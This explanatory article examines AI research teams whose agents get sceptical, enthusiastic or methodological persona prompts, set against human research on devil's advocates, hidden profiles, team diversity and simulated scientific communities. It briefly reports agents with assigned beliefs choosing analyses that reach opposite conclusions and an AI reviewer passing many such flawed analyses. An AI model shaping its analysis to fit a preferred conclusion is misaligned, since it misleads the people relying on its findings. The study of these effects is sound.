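# AI research teams whose members are given different temperaments

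## What it means to give an AI agent a temperament

Language models, such as those in the Claude, Gemini and GPT families, are programs that learn from large amounts of text and answer in text. An agent is a language model that works on a task over several steps, often with tools such as code or search. A multi-agent AI system has several language models, or several copies of one model, working on the same problem. The first papers on agents that argue with one another date from 2023. By 2026, teams of agents were proposing hypotheses, running experiments and writing up the results.

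An AI agent's temperament is the way of weighing evidence that its designer assigns to it. For example, one member of a team may be skeptical, another hopeful, and a third focused on checking the methods. The designer assigns a temperament with a persona prompt, which is text given to the model before the task that describes who it is or what kind of thinker it should be. The underlying model stays the same. A team built this way is called a mixed team, and its designers hope it will find the truth more often than a team of identical copies would.

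In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) built agents on four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, and gave each agent a Python session, a command line and a file editor. Each agent received a dataset and a hypothesis, had at most 250 messages or an hour, and submitted a report with the code behind it. This work covers the middle of a research pipeline, the chain of steps that runs from proposing a claim through testing, analysis and review to a conclusion. Some systems cover the whole pipeline, such as The AI Scientist, which Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*. It generates ideas, drops those too close to published work, runs the experiments, writes the paper and reviews it.

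### Three agents and a blood pressure pill

Take an invented trial. Two hundred patients took a new pill and two hundred took a placebo. Fifty of the patients on the pill dropped out, against ten on the placebo. Among those who stayed, blood pressure fell by 7 points on the pill and by 3 on the placebo, a difference of 4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.8 to 7.2. The claim under examination is that the drug lowers blood pressure. Three agents receive the same file, and each has one extra line in its instructions:

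- "You are a sceptical researcher: assume the drug does nothing until the data leave no other explanation."
- "You are an enthusiastic researcher: you expect the drug to work, so look for the effect and for what follows from it."
- "You are a methodologist: hold no view on the drug, and check how the trial was run and analysed before accepting any result."

The sceptic counts every dropout as a patient whose blood pressure did not change. This shrinks the difference to 2.4 points, the interval now includes zero, and the sceptic concludes that the data do not support the claim. The enthusiast analyses only the patients who finished, reports a difference of 4 points, concludes that the data support the claim, and proposes a second trial at a higher dose. The methodologist reports both figures, explains that the dropouts account for the gap between them, and asks why fifty people stopped taking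 the pill.

None of the three made an arithmetic error. A temperament can change the estimate (2.4 or 4) or the verdict ("supported" or "not supported"), and it can change the verdict without changing the estimate.

Real persona prompts are usually longer. Bertran and colleagues made their sceptical prompt by adding a paragraph to a neutral one, telling the agent to suspect that the hypothesis is false and to expect to disconfirm it unless the data overwhelmingly compel otherwise. In their enthusiastic prompt, they ask the agent to be confident in advance and open about how strong the confirmation turns out to be, and they describe the analysis as the last piece of evidence needed for a paper in a top journal. The sceptical prompt includes no such incentive, so a difference between the two agents could come from the belief or from the prospect of publication. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026)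 ran a cleaner comparison in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*. They stated each persona's belief in one short paragraph and gave both sides the same data, model, number of analyses and directive to analyse rigorously.

At the other extreme, *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) draws its teams from a pool of fifty one-line personas, including a Baroque music theorist, a Roman jurist and a contrarian who must argue the opposite of the majority view. The contrarian is a poor example of a temperament because its position depends on what the others have said and need not depend on the evidence.

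Prompting an agent to have a temperament does not guarantee that it will behave accordingly. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) distinguishes the pattern of behaviour a model shows from the system prompt meant to produce it. A designer has to measure the agent's role fidelity, which is how closely its behaviour matches its assigned temperament. *Beyond Self-Critique* (2026), a system for checking research claims, has an advocate, a sceptic and an arbitrator. It computes how similar the advocate's and sceptic's texts are, and when the score passes 0.85, it runs both agents again and forbids each to repeat the other's claims. This keeps their texts distinct, but it is not evidence that either agent is right. If the two agreed because the case was clear, the rule creates an artificial disagreement.

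### Five differences that all go by the name of diversity

When people call a team of agents diverse, they may mean, among other things, that its members differ in temperament, expertise, assigned task, underlying model or the information they have.

If the agents in the example are given different expertise, their prompts become "You are a cardiologist" and "You are a kidney specialist". The first agent will probably ask whether 4 points is enough to prevent strokes, and the second may look at the patients' salt levels. Both prompts go to the same model, so they add no knowledge and can only steer it towards part of what it learned in training. They also don't determine how easily each agent is convinced, since a cardiologist can be credulous or skeptical.

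When agents differ by task, one might search for earlier trials, another write the analysis code and a third review the report. Most working research systems divide their labour this way. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) has separate agents that generate, map, criticise, rank and improve hypotheses and combine the results, all running on Gemini under a supervisor agent. *ScientistTwo* (2026) assigns its agents to phases of the research cycle, including one that reviews the manuscript and one that answers the review. A reviewing agent can resemble a sceptic, but reviewing is only one stage of the work. A temperament, if it holds, affects what an agent does at every stage, so an enthusiast can be assigned to review hypotheses and a sceptic to propose them.

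Using different underlying models means, for example, running the sceptic on Claude and the enthusiast on Gemini. Marinov (2026), in *Coordinated Use of Large Language Models in Academic Research*, treats this and the division of tasks within one model as separate properties of a research process. Using several models is meant to reduce error correlation, the extent to which members tend to be wrong on the same questions. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) argues that a single model told to play devil's advocate remains bound by its own priors and training data, however many critics it imitates. If the model has learned something false about how blood pressure drugs work, the sceptic and the enthusiast will share the error. The argument is plausible, but Marinov points out that overlapping training data can lead different models to the same mistake too, so agreement between them does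 not establish that an answer is true.

The members might also hold different information. One agent has the trial data, another has a report on side effects, and a third has an earlier trial that failed and that nobody published. Now they have something to tell each other. In the original example they did not, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, proves what follows from that. Let Y be the true answer, S the material that everyone shares, X₁ to X_K the material that only one member holds, and H the transcript of the whole discussion. Write I(A; B | S) for how much B reduces the uncertainty about A once S is known. Then:

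If I(Y; X₁, …, X_K | S) = 0, then I(Y; H | S) = 0.

The members compose their messages from their evidence plus some randomness, so the messages cannot contain more information about the answer than the evidence does. If everyone reads the same file, discussion adds no information, whatever the members' temperaments. But the theorem assumes an ideal reader who has already extracted everything from the evidence, and no real model does that. A second look at the dropouts may well catch something that the first missed. So a sceptic can still help a team that shares one file, but only by getting more out of that file, and there are other ways to get a second look.

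Few experiments separate all five. Das and Roy (2026), in *Collective Intelligence or Collective Error?*, distinguish model diversity, role diversity and what they call behavioural diversity. The last, which covers how an agent reasons and interacts, is the nearest of the three to temperament. Using open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Phi families, they found that unstructured variety gave only modest and inconsistent gains. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, tested personas by using the same three models (of 7 to 8 billion parameters) in both conditions and changing only how the personas were assigned. A study that gives its sceptic both a different model and a different prompt cannot separate the effects of the two.

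### How common personas are

The best count so far of how often agents are given personas covers debate, a procedure in which agents answer, read one another's answers and then revise over one or more rounds. In *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026) reviewed 141 papers found in searches ending in July 2025. Some papers tried more than one design, giving 151 debate set-ups in total. Of these, 81 (53.6%) specify no persona beyond the task itself, 43 (28.5%) have personas that the designers fixed by hand, and 27 (17.9%) generate personas automatically to suit the question.

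So at most 70 of the 151 use personas. The number that use temperaments must be smaller, because the survey's "persona" also includes an agent's background (a cardiologist, a lawyer) and its stance (a side it has to defend). Motger and colleagues give no separate figure for personality, and say that researchers define it less consistently than stance and find it harder to isolate.

The survey also classes 53.6% of the set-ups, or 81, as heterogeneous, meaning that at least two participants have distinct personas. This does not fit with its count of 81 set-ups that have no persona. There are only 151 set-ups, so at least eleven would have to fall into both groups. The reviewers may have counted job-like roles as personas in one place and not in the other, or one figure may be a mistake. The breakdown by assignment does add up to 151. As for models, 81.5% of the set-ups run a debate on a single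 base model and 27.8% mix models, with some trying both. Designers change the prompt more readily than they add a second model, as expected, since writing a new prompt is free.

### What a mixed team has to beat

Suppose the sceptic, the enthusiast and the methodologist discuss the trial and settle on a good answer. We can't credit their temperaments without knowing what would have happened without them, and there are four other obvious explanations for the result.

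The weakest baseline for a team with mixed temperaments is a single agent with a neutral prompt. Beating it proves little, since a team of three gets three attempts. A stronger baseline is a set of clones, several runs of the same model with the same instructions, whose answers go to a vote. The clones' answers vary because a model picks its words partly at random, and voting often beats a single run by a fair margin, as long as the clones' errors are not too closely correlated. Clones that debate are the fairest test of temperament itself, because they have everything the mixed team has except the personas. The last baseline, a team of different models with identical prompts, shows whether varying the models would have produced more variety than varying the temperaments.

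The vote is hard to apply to research reports, because nine essays may have no most common answer. For free-form output, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends a different comparison, in which clones write independent reports and one further run reads them all and writes the conclusion.

All of these comparisons need a matched budget, in which both sides may generate the same number of answers or tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write). Debates are expensive, and the number of agents understates the expense. If K agents talk for T rounds and each reads the others' latest messages, the cost of the debate in single answers is

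KT + (T − 1) K (K − 1) r,

where r is the answer's share of the tokens in one ordinary exchange of prompt and answer. Three agents over two rounds, with prompts and answers of equal length, come to 6 + 3 = 9. The rival to a three-member debate is therefore a vote among nine clones.

*PACE* re-examined nine published studies and found 123 comparisons in which a multi-agent system had beaten a single run. When the multi-agent systems were compared with repeated sampling instead, 53 of those gains fell to zero or below. A comparison can still be useful when the budgets differ, but it can then support only one conclusion, depending on which system had the larger budget. The mixed team can be credited with a gain only if the baseline used at least as large a budget, and a gain can be ruled out if a baseline that used no more than the team did as well.

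Even the compute that a team uses is hard to measure. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) counts both the tokens that an agent writes and those that its colleagues read, and calls for comparing a team with the best single agent at the same total. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) matches only the budget that the experimenter requests, on the grounds that providers' token counts are unreliable. Agents that analyse data also use compute when they run tools. An enthusiast that runs forty regressions has used more than a sceptic that runs four, even if both write reports of the same length.

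### What counts as success

A mixed team can do better than its rivals in several senses, and a gain in one is not automatically a gain in another.

The simplest measure is the share of correct answers on questions with a known solution. Most debate studies use school mathematics or multiple-choice science questions for this. The blood pressure claim has no known answer, so a team might instead give a probability that a larger trial will confirm the effect. Such forecasts are calibrated if about 70% of the claims that the team rates at 70% turn out to be true.

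A team's calibration can improve while its accuracy stays the same. Suppose five clones agree on every question and are right on 80% of them. If the vote share is used as a measure of confidence, it gives 100%, which is far too high. Adding a sixth member that always votes against the rest leaves the majority answer and the 80% accuracy unchanged, but lowers the vote share to five in six, or 83%. The team now looks almost perfectly calibrated, even though the dissenter did no reasoning about the questions. *DiscoUQ* (2026) uses this kind of vote share as its baseline measure of confidence for a team of five agents with different reasoning styles, one of them a devil's advocate.

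New ideas often can't be checked yet, so judges rate them. Co-Scientist ranks its hypotheses in a tournament of pairwise comparisons. Lu and colleagues submitted three papers by The AI Scientist to a conference workshop that accepted 70% of its submissions, and one scored above the threshold. They also built an automated reviewer that predicts conference acceptance about as well as human reviewers do. Such scores measure reviewers' preferences, so an enthusiast that proposes the blood pressure pill as a treatment for dementia may well score higher for novelty than a colleague that proposes repeating the trial, even though the enthusiast is less likely to be right.

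The hardest test is whether a claim survives replication with new data. This test is slow, and a team can do well on it by claiming very little. Suppose 30 out of 100 claims are true. An enthusiastic team endorses 50, of which 25 hold up, while a sceptical team endorses 10, of which 9 hold up. The sceptical team has a success rate of 90%, compared with 50% for the enthusiastic team, but it misses 21 true claims while the enthusiastic team misses 5. Which team is better depends on how much harm comes from endorsing a false claim and from missing a true one, and both harms are very different for a drug than for a line of code.

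Peer review is a poor substitute for replication here. In the experiment by Miao and colleagues, agents with opposing beliefs, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, analysed the same data and often came to opposite conclusions. An AI reviewer running on GPT-5.4 found no major methodological error in 137 of the 160 analyses and passed both sides at similar rates. Opposite conclusions cannot both be true, so some of the reports that passed were wrong.

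## Human groups with real dissenters and assigned ones

An agent with a sceptical persona prompt argues against a claim because its designer asked it to. Human groups do something similar when they appoint a devil's advocate, a member whose job is to argue against whatever the others favour. The name comes from the Catholic Church, which from 1587 had someone make the case against each proposed saint. The Church dropped the traditional post in 1983. When it later considered Mother Teresa, it heard instead from Christopher Hitchens, a writer who had already called her a fraud. Psychologists call dissent like his authentic, because the speaker believes it, and they call requested dissent contrived.

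### The same script from two kinds of dissenter

Charlan Nemeth, the psychologist who tells this story in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), ran two experiments in which real and assigned dissenters made the same arguments. In the first, begun in 1998, four people sat at a table with partitions between them and discussed a personal injury case by computer. They had to agree on compensation, choosing from eight bands that ran from "$1 to $75,000" up to "over $525,000". Every participant started below $150,000. The experimenters had written all the messages that each participant received. In one condition, the other three agreed with the participant. In another, one of them argued for high compensation. In the third, that person made the same arguments, but at the experimenter's request.

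Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced the authentic dissenter produced the most thoughts of their own, rather than paraphrases of what they had read, and considered both sides. Those who had faced the devil's advocate wrote more in defence of their original position. Nemeth concludes that the technique has the opposite of its intended effect. But the comparison she describes shows only that people who faced a devil's advocate were more one-sided than those who faced an authentic dissenter, not that they were more one-sided than people who faced no critic.

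One possible explanation was that nobody knew what the devil's advocate really thought. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers tested this in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001), using groups of four that discussed a management problem over eight rounds. An accomplice typed the dissenting comments from a fixed script. She was an authentic dissenter in one condition and a devil's advocate in the other three, where her own opinion was either unknown, known to match the majority's, or known to match the case she was arguing. The only difference between this last devil's advocate and the authentic dissenter was that somebody had asked the devil's advocate to speak.

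Dissent lost its benefit when the dissenter had been asked to argue the case. When participants then listed as many solutions to the problem as they could, those who had heard the authentic dissenter came up with more solutions, and more creative ones, than those who had heard a devil's advocate. Results were similar for all three devil's advocates, even when the group knew that the advocate believed her own case.

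Since the words were identical, the difference must lie in how the listeners took them. Nemeth suggests that a person who holds an unpopular view and sticks to it shows courage, which makes others consider that they may be wrong. She also points out that nobody can persuade someone playing a role to change position, so listeners have less reason to engage. Neither explanation carries over easily to AI agents. A language model that receives a colleague's messages but not the colleague's persona prompt may have no evidence that the disagreement was assigned. It might therefore respond to assigned dissent as it would to real dissent, unless the designer announces the roles.

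The script also supplied the devil's advocate with her arguments. In a real meeting she would have to think of arguments for a case she doesn't believe, and they might be poor. The gap between real and assigned dissent could therefore be wider outside the laboratory than Nemeth found.

Neither experiment measured whether anyone got closer to the truth. There is no correct sum for pain and suffering, and a longer list of solutions may contain no better first choice. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) came closer to the habits that matter in research by examining which further information a group asks for once it has a favourite option. Left alone, groups tend to ask for material that supports the favourite. The experiment put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. Some groups agreed at the outset and others had a member who preferred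 a different option, and some groups of each kind used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than the devil's advocate to prevent one-sided requests for information.

### The case for the assigned critic

Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis had more favourable results for the role. According to De Dreu and Weingart's (2003) summary, people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who were not. Valacich and Schwenk report in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* that devil's advocacy also improves group performance compared with approaches that rely on an expert and involve no conflict. They report the same benefit for dialectical inquiry, a related technique in which the critic must also argue for a counterproposal.

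A long literature compares devil's advocacy with dialectical inquiry. Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, counts 52 studies since 1969. The experiments, mostly on students, favour devil's advocacy, while the case and field studies, mostly on practising managers, support dialectical inquiry. *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, by Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, reports an experiment with 25 groups in which those with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions for a plan but took longer to write it.

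Much of the apparent conflict between Schwenk and Nemeth comes from their different baselines. Schwenk compared an assigned critic with no critic, whereas Nemeth was mainly interested in how an assigned critic compares with a real one. An assigned critic could easily be worse than a real dissenter and still better than no critic. Some conflict remains, because Nemeth reports that only authentic dissent increased the number of solutions, while Schwenk's results would suggest that devil's advocates should help at least a little. But a critic may be more useful for judging a proposal than for producing a list of ideas.

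The favourable evidence on assigned dissent has a problem too. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, accept that these techniques improve decisions, but point out that the techniques also impose a structure on the discussion. A group that must state its proposal, hear an attack on it and then respond follows a more orderly procedure than a group that just talks, and may well spend longer on the problem. The gain could come from the procedure, regardless of who plays the critic. Comparisons of AI teams have a similar problem when the teams' budgets are not matched.

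Real and assigned dissent can also be combined. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, asked people how they would divide money between two alternatives, then formed groups of three whose members either agreed or disagreed. Some groups of each kind had a devil's advocate. They measured escalation, the tendency to persist with a losing course of action or put more into it. Escalation fell over a series of decisions in the groups that had both a real disagreement and a devil's advocate. Perhaps having a devil's advocate gave a member who already had doubts an occasion to voice them. If so, an assigned critic has much less to offer a group in which everybody privately agrees, which is when people usually want one. Escalating less isn't always the better decision, and the paper discusses how rational the behaviour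 was.

### Facts that only one member knows

To test whether dissent leads to better answers, an experiment needs a problem with a best answer that the group is likely to miss. Psychologists use a task called the hidden profile, in which a group has to choose between options. All the members know some of the relevant facts, and each also knows facts that the others don't. They can identify the best option only by pooling what they know.

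Suppose three people are choosing between two candidates for a teaching job, Ada and Ben, and every fact counts equally. The arrangement below follows a table from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, but the facts are invented.

| Member | Knows in favour of Ada | Knows in favour of Ben |
|---|---|---|
| X | clear lecturer; won a grant | experienced; well organised; can start at once |
| Y | clear lecturer; wrote a textbook | experienced; well organised; can start at once |
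| Z | clear lecturer; speaks the students' language | experienced; well organised; can start at once |

Each member sees two points for Ada and three for Ben, so all three would vote for Ben. Together they know four points for Ada but only the same three for Ben, so Ada is the better choice.

Discussion can fail to fix this because facts that everyone knows are more likely to be mentioned. Suppose each member has a 50% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact that all three know goes unmentioned only if all three leave it out, so it comes up with probability 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875. A fact known to one member comes up with probability 0.5. On average, the group will hear 3 × 0.875 = 2.6 points for Ben and 0.875 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.4 for Ada. People also tend to mention facts that support their own choice. If that reduces each member's chance of mentioning a point for Ada to 30%, the average for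 Ada drops to 1.6, and the discussion makes Ben look better than he did before.

More discussion helps. If the group goes round the table four times, with the same chances each time, it will hear an average of 3.3 points for Ada and 3.0 for Ben. But groups rarely have a reason to continue when everyone agrees after the first round.

*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) introduced the task with groups of four students choosing a student president from three candidates. Candidate A had eight good points, and B and C had four each. When every member received all the facts, 15 of 18 groups (83%) chose A. When the experimenters divided up A's good points so that each member saw only two, 7 of 38 groups (18%) chose A. Discussion made things worse in the condition designed to make B the early favourite, where B's support among individuals rose from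 61% before the discussion to 75% after it. In all seven groups that chose A, at least two members had preferred A from the start.

In a later experiment, reported in *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998), groups of three chose between two professors competing for a teaching award. The groups spent more time discussing facts that everyone already knew, but the quality of their decisions depended only on how much they discussed facts that not everyone knew. Researchers have since given hidden-profile tasks to groups of language models as well.

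### Disagreement when nobody is right

In one version of their experiment, Stasser and Titus gave two members of each group a file that favoured B and the other two a file that favoured C, expecting the disagreement to help bring out the case for A. These groups chose A no more often than groups whose files all favoured B. The rates were 12% and 24%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

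Schulz-Hardt and colleagues think the test failed because it produced too little disagreement. Students did not always prefer the candidate their file was meant to favour, and at most 15 of the 57 groups had the intended pattern of opinions. In their own experiment, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues therefore asked each person for a preference first, then built the groups from the answers.

Each group had to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. Candidate C had seven good points and three bad ones, and the others each had four good and six bad. But each member's file listed only three good and three bad points for C, and four good and two bad for each of the others. Most people therefore preferred one of the three weaker candidates, and all three members of a group could prefer different candidates without any of them being right. The experimenters told the groups that some facts were known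 to only one member and that one candidate was clearly the best. They analysed 135 groups of three.

| What the members knew and preferred | Groups | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| All knew every fact | 19 | 100% |
| Facts divided; all preferred the same weaker candidate | 28 | 7% |
| Facts divided; members disagreed, nobody preferred the best | 46 | 26% |
| Facts divided; members disagreed, one preferred the best | 42 | 62% |

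When all the members of a group initially preferred wrong answers, disagreement among them raised the group's success rate from 7% to 26%. A vote on their initial preferences could not have produced this gain, because a vote can only pick an option that somebody supports. The same limit applies to identical AI agents that each answer once and then vote.

On the videotapes, groups with disagreement talked for about 26 minutes on average, against 15 for groups that agreed, and mentioned 71% of the available facts against 54%. In one group that agreed, members stated their preferences, found that they matched, and ended the discussion without mentioning any facts. The disagreeing groups were also less inclined to repeat facts that everyone already knew or that supported the speaker's preference. The statistical analysis suggests that longer and fuller discussion explained most of the effect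 of disagreement, because some of the extra discussion concerned candidate C.

This is the best evidence that dissent is useful even when the dissenter is mistaken, but it is not strong. The difference between 7% and 26% comes from two successes in one condition and twelve in the other, with a p-value of .044. If one more of the 28 agreeing groups had picked C, the same test would have given about .11. Given this and the earlier failure by Stasser and Titus, the effect is plausible but its size is very uncertain. The jump from 26% to 62% when one member favours the best candidate is much more secure (p = .001). Having three different opinions instead of a two-to-one split made no difference to the success rate.

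In a mixed team of agents, a persona prompt can produce disagreement at will, so it might lead to longer and fuller discussion. But it can't ensure that one of the agents starts with the right answer, which was the larger of those two gains. It also doesn't create the private facts that made discussion valuable.

Groups may also be able to have this kind of discussion without a dissenter. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite an experiment by Postmes, Spears and Cihangir (2001) in which a norm of critical discussion improved decisions on hidden profiles. They suggest that such norms might let even groups that agree discuss a problem as if they disagreed. The equivalent for agents would be to tell every member to look for unmentioned evidence, and a team instructed this way would be a good alternative to test against a team with one designated sceptic.

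Groups need to combine their members' facts and views as well as bring them into the open. Brodbeck, Kugler and colleagues, in *Group-level integrative complexity*, separated these two steps in an experiment with four conditions, each with twelve groups of four students. Disagreement helped the groups distinguish different perspectives, while a procedure for recapping the discussion step by step helped them combine those perspectives.

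### Diverse teams outside the laboratory

The benefits of variety are far smaller in ordinary teams, which, unlike the laboratory groups, are not designed so that disagreement has something to bring out. The largest meta-analysis, *The Relationship Between Team Diversity and Team Performance* (Wallrich, Opara and colleagues, 2024), covers 615 reports and 2,638 effect sizes. It separates demographic diversity (such as age, sex and ethnicity), job-related diversity (such as training and function) and cognitive diversity (differences in how members think and what they value). All three are associated with better performance on average, but each correlation is below 0.1.

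A correlation of 0.1 means that diversity accounts for 1% of the variation in performance. A team that is more diverse than the median has about a 53% chance of also performing better than the median. The relationship was somewhat more favourable for complex tasks and for those that require creativity and innovation, which is encouraging for research teams. But cognitive diversity, the kind closest to temperament, had a similarly weak relationship with performance overall.

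An average near zero can hide large gains in some teams and large losses in others. These correlations also don't show what would happen if a manager changed a team's membership, because organisations don't assign people to teams at random. They do rule out the idea that variety of any sort reliably makes a team better.

Personality is even closer to what a persona prompt is meant to supply. *Deep-Level Composition Variables as Predictors of Team Performance* (Bell, 2007) combined studies of personality, values and abilities in teams, and looked separately at a team's average on each trait, its highest and lowest members, and the spread between members. In studies of real workplaces, the strong predictors of performance included average conscientiousness, average openness to experience, and the agreeableness of the least agreeable member, all of which measure how much of a trait the team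 has. The spread between members, which a designer changes by mixing temperaments, was not a strong predictor in those studies.

*Effects of Racial Diversity on Complex Thinking in College Students* reports an experiment in which 357 students at three American universities held small-group discussions. The researchers separately varied each group's racial mix (Black and white) and its mix of opinions. The other members saw both racial minorities and opinion minorities as contributing something new. Both kinds of diversity had generally positive effects on integrative complexity, a measure of how far people distinguish and connect different points of view. Like Nemeth's thought lists, this measures the form of people's thinking, not whether their conclusions were correct.

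Disagreement also has drawbacks that a one-hour experiment with strangers is unlikely to show. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues note that in natural groups it tends to prolong discussion, weaken cohesion and lead some members to disengage. De Dreu and Weingart's meta-analysis found that teams with more conflict over their tasks performed worse, with a correlation of about −0.2. Some of this correlation may arise because teams with failing projects have more to argue about. Agents don't resent one another as colleagues do, so an artificial team could have an advantage here, although disagreement would still prolong its discussions.

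### Scientists who differ by disposition

So far, real disagreement has meant that people prefer different options, whatever the reason. In the hidden profile experiments, they did so mostly because they had read different files. A mixed team of agents relies instead on members who read the same evidence and weigh it differently. There is some evidence that human scientists do this too.

*Differences in psychologists' cognitive traits are associated with scientific divides* (Sulik, Rim and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 7,973 researchers in the psychological sciences about their research topics, their positions on open questions in the field, and cognitive traits such as tolerance for ambiguity. The researchers' positions were associated with both their topics and their traits. These associations appeared in their publication histories as well as in their answers.

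This makes it less likely that scientific disputes arise only because people have seen different data. If traits partly determine which side people take, more data may not be enough to bring the sides together. But the study is correlational, so people's careers could instead have shaped their traits. For example, years in a field with messy results might make anyone more tolerant of ambiguity.

The survey also leaves open whether a field gains from having both kinds of researcher. Temperament could lead psychologists to explore different possibilities, which would be useful, or keep them attached to positions the evidence has undermined. Testing this would require changing the mix of temperaments in a discipline and watching what happens, which is possible only in computer models of scientific communities.

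### Adversarial collaboration

Scientists who already disagree don't need a devil's advocate, but they need a way to make their disagreement productive. They usually run separate experiments and criticise each other's in print. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, tried an alternative called adversarial collaboration. The opponents agree beforehand on tests that bear on their dispute, run them with the help of a neutral arbiter, and publish the results together.

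The dispute was about a famous error that many people make after reading a description of Linda, who sounds like a political activist. They judge it more likely that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Hertwig held that the error disappears when the question is about frequencies (out of 100 women like Linda, how many are bank tellers?). Where the error had persisted, he argued, some people had read "bank tellers and feminists" as the two groups added together. Kahneman disagreed. Mellers acted as arbiter while the two sides worked out and tested new wordings to remove the ambiguity.

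Each side in such a project has a reason to look for weaknesses in the other's design, and it believes its own case, a conviction that Nemeth found missing in the devil's advocate. Agreeing on methods also prevents either side from waiting for the results and then choosing the analysis that suits it, which conviction alone would not do. The opposed agents in the experiment by Miao and colleagues were free to choose their analyses this way. A designer could prevent that by making the two agents settle on an analysis before either sees the data.

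Even then they might not agree on what the result means. Hertwig and Kahneman chose the tests together and accepted the data, but their joint paper still gives two interpretations.

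## Models of scientific communities with bold and cautious members

Philosophers and economists have built models of scientific communities whose members they can change at will. The simulated scientists follow a few equations or lines of code. They are much simpler than people or language models, but this simplicity lets researchers see exactly why a mixture of bold and cautious members helps when it does.

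### A likely approach and an unlikely one

The oldest argument for variety does not depend on differences in temperament. Suppose six scientists are working on a problem with two possible approaches, exactly one of which is right. Approach A has a 70% chance of being right, and approach B has a 30% chance. Each scientist on the right approach has a 50% chance of finding the answer, independently of the others, so the probability that at least one of n scientists on it finds the answer is 1 − 0.5ⁿ.

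| Scientists on A | Scientists on B | Chance that someone finds the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 68.9% |
| 5 | 1 | 82.8% |
| 4 | 2 | 88.1% |
| 3 | 3 | 87.5% |

The community does best when two of the six scientists work on B, the approach that is probably wrong. But a scientist who only wants to work on the correct approach will choose A, and if all six think this way, nobody works on B.

Philip Kitcher argued in 1990 that scientists who want fame may serve the community better. Suppose the first to find the answer gets all the credit, and everyone on the successful approach is equally likely to be first. With all six scientists on A, each has an 11.5% chance of the credit. A scientist who moves to B has a 15% chance, so one will move. A second won't follow, because their chance would fall from about 14% to 11%. The community settles with five on A and one on B, which is worse than the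 best division but much better than having everyone on A. Michael Strevens made a related case in 2003 for the priority rule, the custom of rewarding only the first discoverer. According to *Network Models in Philosophy of Science* (2013), a set of lecture notes, he claimed that the rule encourages a beneficial diversity of methods.

Philosophers call this the division of cognitive labour. *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson 2015) distinguishes two things the phrase covers: epistemic coordination, in which people work on different projects, and cognitive diversity, in which they choose projects in different ways. Kitcher and Strevens explain only coordination, because the scientists in their models all reason the same way. The designer of an AI team could get the full benefit in this example by telling four clones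 to try A and two to try B.

### Followers and mavericks

In Kitcher's model, scientists know in advance how likely each approach is to succeed. Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, dropped that assumption and had scientists learn the value of an approach by trying it.

They represented a research topic as a landscape. Each point on the map is an approach, meaning a particular combination of question, instruments, method of analysis and background theory. The height of the ground is the importance of what that approach would reveal. Their map had 101 by 101 squares, with opposite edges joined, and was flat except for two hills. The simulated scientists started on the flat ground and moved according to one of three rules:

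- Controls ignore everybody else. They keep going while the ground rises, and step back and turn when it falls.
- Followers look at the eight squares around them for any that someone has already visited. If one of these is higher than their own square, they move there. Otherwise they try an unvisited neighbour.
- Mavericks prefer squares that nobody has visited. They keep moving on to new ones unless the last step took them downhill, in which case they step back and pick a new direction.

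Ten mavericks found both summits in 99% of runs, in 80 rounds on average. Ten followers never found both, and 200 followers did so in only 12% of runs. Ten controls succeeded in 95% of runs, but took a median of about 2,550 rounds. Weisberg and Muldoon also measured "epistemic progress", the share of the hill squares that anyone had visited. 400 mavericks reached 90%, compared with 17% for 400 followers.

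Weisberg and Muldoon then mixed mavericks with followers. Adding ten mavericks to 400 followers raised progress from 17% to 28%, and adding ten to 100 followers raised it from 7% to 15%. These are relative increases of about 65% and 114%, though the paper reports them as 165% and 214%. Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that mavericks not only explore but also leave trails that draw stuck followers towards the hills. As evidence, they pointed out that ten mavericks added more progress to the larger group, 11 percentage points against 8.

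Their own figures make this doubtful. Ten mavericks with no followers covered 12% of the hills in the same number of rounds, which is more than either gain. The mixed communities therefore covered no more ground than the two groups would have separately, provided their paths didn't overlap.

The paper's reason for having any followers, when mavericks do so much better, is that followers cost less. A follower can borrow colleagues' techniques and equipment, whereas a maverick has to start afresh, so a community on a budget should have a few mavericks and many followers. That is plausible for human scientists, but the paper's model doesn't include costs, so it can't be used to find the best ratio. The argument is much weaker for agents on the same language model, because a bold persona prompt costs about as much to run as a timid one.

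### A bug in the followers

Alexander and colleagues inspected the code behind the simulations and found mistakes in two of the three rules. Controls on flat ground stood still 98% of the time, which explains why they were so slow. The mistake in the followers' rule was a single symbol. Followers were supposed to move to a visited square only if it was higher than their own, but the code also let them move to one that was equally high. A lone follower would take one step and then step back, because the square it had just left counted as visited. Most followers spent the whole simulation going back and forth between two squares.

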